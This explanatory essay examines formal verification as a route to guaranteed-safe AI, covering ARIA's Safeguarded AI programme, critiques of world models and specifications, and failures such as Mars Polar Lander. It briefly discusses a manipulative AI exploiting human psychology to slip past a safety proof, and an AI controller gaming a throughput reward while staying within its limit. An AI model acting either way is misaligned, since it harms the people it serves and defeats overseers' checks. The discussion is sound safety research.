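The specification is that the pressure p is at most 10 bar at all times. To prove it, suppose p ≤ 10 at one reading. If the gauge reads more than 9.5, the valve closes, and p stays at or below 10 until the next reading. Otherwise the true pressure is at most 9.5 + 0.2 = 9.7, and it can rise by at most 0.3 in the next second, to at most 10. So if the tank starts at or below 10 bar, it stays there.

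This proof is short enough to count as level 10. It covers every possible neural network and every pattern of gas demand without predicting the pressure. The model only sets limits on what can happen, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend when exact prediction is impossible.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the four assumptions. Ice could block the gauge, a fault upstream could make gas flow in faster, or the valve could stick open. The third assumption can fail even if all the equipment works. If the sun warms the gas from 20 °C to 60 °C while the valve is closed, an absolute pressure of 9 bar rises to about 10.2 bar. The engineers could add temperature to the model and a relief valve to the tank, but the new proof would then assume that the relief valve opens.

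The specification may also miss the safety goal, which is presumably that nobody gets hurt. A corroded tank might burst at 8 bar.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024. The plan was for AI systems to do useful work in areas like power grids and clinical trials, but only through a "gatekeeper" that required mathematical guarantees. If this worked, it might persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

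The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on applications. ARIA planned to give another £18 million to one organisation to train AI models for the task, but cancelled this part in November 2025, shortly before the deadline to apply. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

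ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had been meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. This depended partly on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA by then considered refuted. Nora Ammann adds in the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had taken over as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser.

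The programme now has two parts. One is an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people check them. ARIA moved the £18 million for training models to this part. The other part applies such methods to cybersecurity. ARIA is backing it with £22 million for eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes the call for these projects, which set eight-week work cycles, with an independent team attacking the results in each one.

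Much of the finished work is theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the 22 projects on the mathematics of world models and specifications had closed by September 2026. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The toolkit is still being built, and ARIA describes demonstrating guarantees in a critical domain as future work. The programme ends in late 2027.

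ARIA attributes the changes to the pace of AI and international politics, so they don't show that the original plan was impossible. However, the programme will now do less to test the hardest part of the plan, which is modelling the world outside computers. Proving a firewall correct requires a model of computers and networks, which engineers designed to behave predictably, whereas proving an AI system safe for a hospital would require a model of patients and staff. Ammann hopes to extend the methods to physical systems later.

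### Modelling people and biology

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no adequate world model exists for the threats that matter most. To prove that a DNA synthesizer can't make anything harmful, one would have to predict what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation modelled 20 minutes of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and some diseases take years to develop. A model of the body would also need data about the body's initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

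In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds is just as doubtful and estimates that the DNA proposal needs something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

A commenter on Dickson's article replied that the proposal was much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that it never makes anything on the list would not require simulating the body. This answers Dickson's argument for the narrow proposal, but the list can contain only sequences that somebody already considers dangerous. If an AI system designed a new virus, the machine might make it without violating the specification.

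Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would have to predict the results of complicated plans. This isn't very convincing, because a safety proof has to exclude every harmful plan, which may take far more knowledge than an attacker needs to find one that works. The AI system's predictions might also come from a network that people can't inspect, which would put them near the bottom of the world-model scale.

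People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and they point out that such a model would be a general intelligence. They suggest giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to cover them all. This works for the tank, where the proof holds no matter when an operator asks for gas.

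Chatbots are harder to prove safe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the 2024 paper, says the approach is meant for AI that may be unsafe to talk to because it could exploit human psychology. A commenter asks how anyone would construct a set certain to include everything people might do under such influence. If the set includes every possible action, almost no useful system could be proved safe, because a person might respond to any message by doing something terrible. But if the set leaves some actions out, a manipulative system might cause them. Such a system could be limited to outputs that a machine can check, such as tank controllers, but the commenter asks how much economically valuable work that would leave.

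### Limits on the probability of failure

Dickson also criticises advocates for promising that complex systems will never fail. Agustín Martínez Suñe, who later joined ARIA's programme, replied that this misrepresents the 2024 paper, because the specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. The paper also explains how to account for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof covers n steps, then

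P(the system meets the specification for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

For the tank, each step is one second. If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 92% for a day but practically zero for a year, which has 31.5 million seconds. The proof then no longer guarantees anything useful for the year, though the tank won't necessarily fail, because many errors in the model would be harmless. To get a bound of 99.7% for a year, ε has to be about one in ten billion.

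That figure has to come from evidence. To be 95% confident of it from observation alone, engineers would need about 950 years of operation without an error in the model. They could get this in one year by watching 950 similar tanks, so the method seems workable for common industrial equipment. They couldn't do the same for a new kind of AI that has just appeared in a society, because there aren't 950 similar societies to observe. Dickson's distinction between an estimate and a guarantee therefore still partly applies, because the bound follows with certainty from ε, but ε is itself an estimate.

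Dalrymple and colleagues reply to these doubts that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would not settle which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about some cases. They consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, which can be a genuine photograph shown in the wrong context.

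Engineers usually replace a vague goal with something they can measure, such as replacing "nobody gets hurt" with a pressure limit of 10 bar. A measure that works well in normal use may fail once a system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the tank has always stayed at about 6 bar, and the company installs an AI controller rewarded for throughput. The controller might swing the pressure between 2 and 10 bar hundreds of times a day. This would never break the limit, but the repeated strain could crack the metal.

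Dalrymple and colleagues offer several partial answers. It can be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to define than "the camera software recognises pedestrians correctly". A specification can also be stricter than necessary, for instance by forbidding a system to influence anything outside its task. AI could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict, much as TiCoder does with tests. The difficulty also isn't unique to proofs, because most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for.

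Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave this to collective deliberation, and ARIA's programme includes research on how groups with different preferences could agree on a specification. Such agreement seems realistic for the pressure limit of a tank, but it would be much harder to reach for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

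### A proof about a model and a physical machine

Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered errors in the code, but not failures caused by the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating that share would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

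The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith set out this objection in 1985 in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper written for a conference on accidental nuclear war. In one of his examples, from October 1960, an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers had not considered.

Smith argues that programmers always begin by forming a model that keeps some features of the world and ignores the rest, then write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A proof compares the program with the specification, so Smith thinks it should count as a proof of consistency, not of correctness. No mathematical theory covers the relationship between the model and the world. Yet a computer that launches missiles acts on the whole world, including what the model omits. A proof that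 the warning system reported every large object above the horizon would have succeeded, even though those objects include the moon.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger claim in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), that verification can't guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He distinguished a program as an abstract object, about which one can prove theorems, from a program as a cause of what a physical machine does. He argued that only observation can support claims about what a machine will do.

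Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They objected that it misrepresented the aims of verification, since people in the field already knew that a proof concerns a mathematical model. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model, and the calculation is still useful. A proof removes one source of error and leaves a list of assumptions, called the trusted computing base, for people to test.

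Fetzer is right that a proof can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave, but the verificationists are right that this matters little in practice, at least on ordinary computers. For example, Csmith's tests ran on real machines and found no error in CompCert's verified optimisation passes. From 2012 to 2017, the American military research programme HACMS built verified flight-control software, including some for a helicopter that carried a crew, and expert attackers could not break into it. This is strong evidence that the software resists hacking, but it doesn't show that the helicopter couldn't crash.

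Attackers can also exploit physical effects that a proof ignores, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people have hacked formally verified systems this way. In one well-known technique, rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same row of memory cells until bits change in a neighbouring row, which the computer's logical model doesn't allow. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore extend the proofs down to the hardware, starting with simple sensors and memory devices that reveal any tampering.

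Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. A user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need thorough and continual inspections, which AI companies may refuse. Ammann lists the problem among the programme's open challenges and suggests adapting methods from cryptography and supply-chain security.

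*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who makes the objection more philosophically. He fears that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. In a system like the tank, a sticking valve is far more likely to cause a problem than new physics is.

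### Accidents in which the software met its requirements

Records of accidents and near misses give some idea of how often the description of the world is at fault. In 1993 the computer scientist Robyn Lutz published a study of 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 197 as safety-related, and only three of those were coding mistakes. Most of the others came from missing or misunderstood requirements, or from misunderstandings about how the software fitted together with the rest of the spacecraft.

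A proof that the code met its written requirements would therefore have caught very few of these errors. But the figures come from a late stage of testing, when programmers had probably already removed most coding mistakes, so they don't show that such mistakes are rare in general. The hundreds of bugs Claude found in open-source libraries suggest that they aren't rare.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied software accidents for decades, reaches a similar conclusion about accidents themselves. In Leveson's analyses, nearly all serious accidents involving software trace back to flawed requirements, and the software often did exactly what its specification required. (Leveson also signed the letter against Fetzer, so one can hold this view and still think verification worthwhile.)

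One of Leveson's examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The spacecraft was meant to descend on its engines and shut them off when it touched the ground. Each of its three legs had a sensor that signalled contact, and the software treated two consecutive signals from a leg as a landing. The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so nobody knows for certain what happened, but JPL's investigators considered this sequence the most likely:

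1. About 1,500 metres above the surface, the legs unfolded. The jolt made at least one sensor signal contact for a fraction of a second, and the software recorded a landing.
2. At 40 metres, the software began to act on the landing record. It found that the lander had already "landed" and shut off the engines.
3. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. It fell the remaining distance and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, far too fast to survive.

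Engineers knew from tests that unfolding the legs could cause false signals. A higher-level requirement prohibited the software from using the sensors until the lander was near the ground, but neither that requirement nor the programmers' own mentioned false signals, which were the reason for it. The programmers let the software record a signal earlier and only delayed acting on the record. Leveson therefore counts both the legs and the software as having worked as specified. The software arguably broke the intention of the higher-level requirement, but a verifier can't check an intention that nobody has written down.

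One test nearly revealed the fault. The engineers unfolded the legs, but the sensors were wired wrongly. They fixed the wiring and then repeated only the touchdown part of the test.

The argument that connected the software to a safe landing had the same form as the one for `purge`:

- Specification: if the software shuts off the engines, a leg sensor has signalled contact twice in a row.
- Assumption: if a leg sensor signals contact twice in a row, the lander is on the ground.
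- Requirement: if the software shuts off the engines, the lander is on the ground.

A verifier would have accepted this inference, and a proof that the code met the specification would also have succeeded. The method Dalrymple and colleagues propose would have required someone to write the second line into a world model, where an engineer who had seen the leg tests could have objected to it. That engineer would still have had to read the model and remember the false signals.
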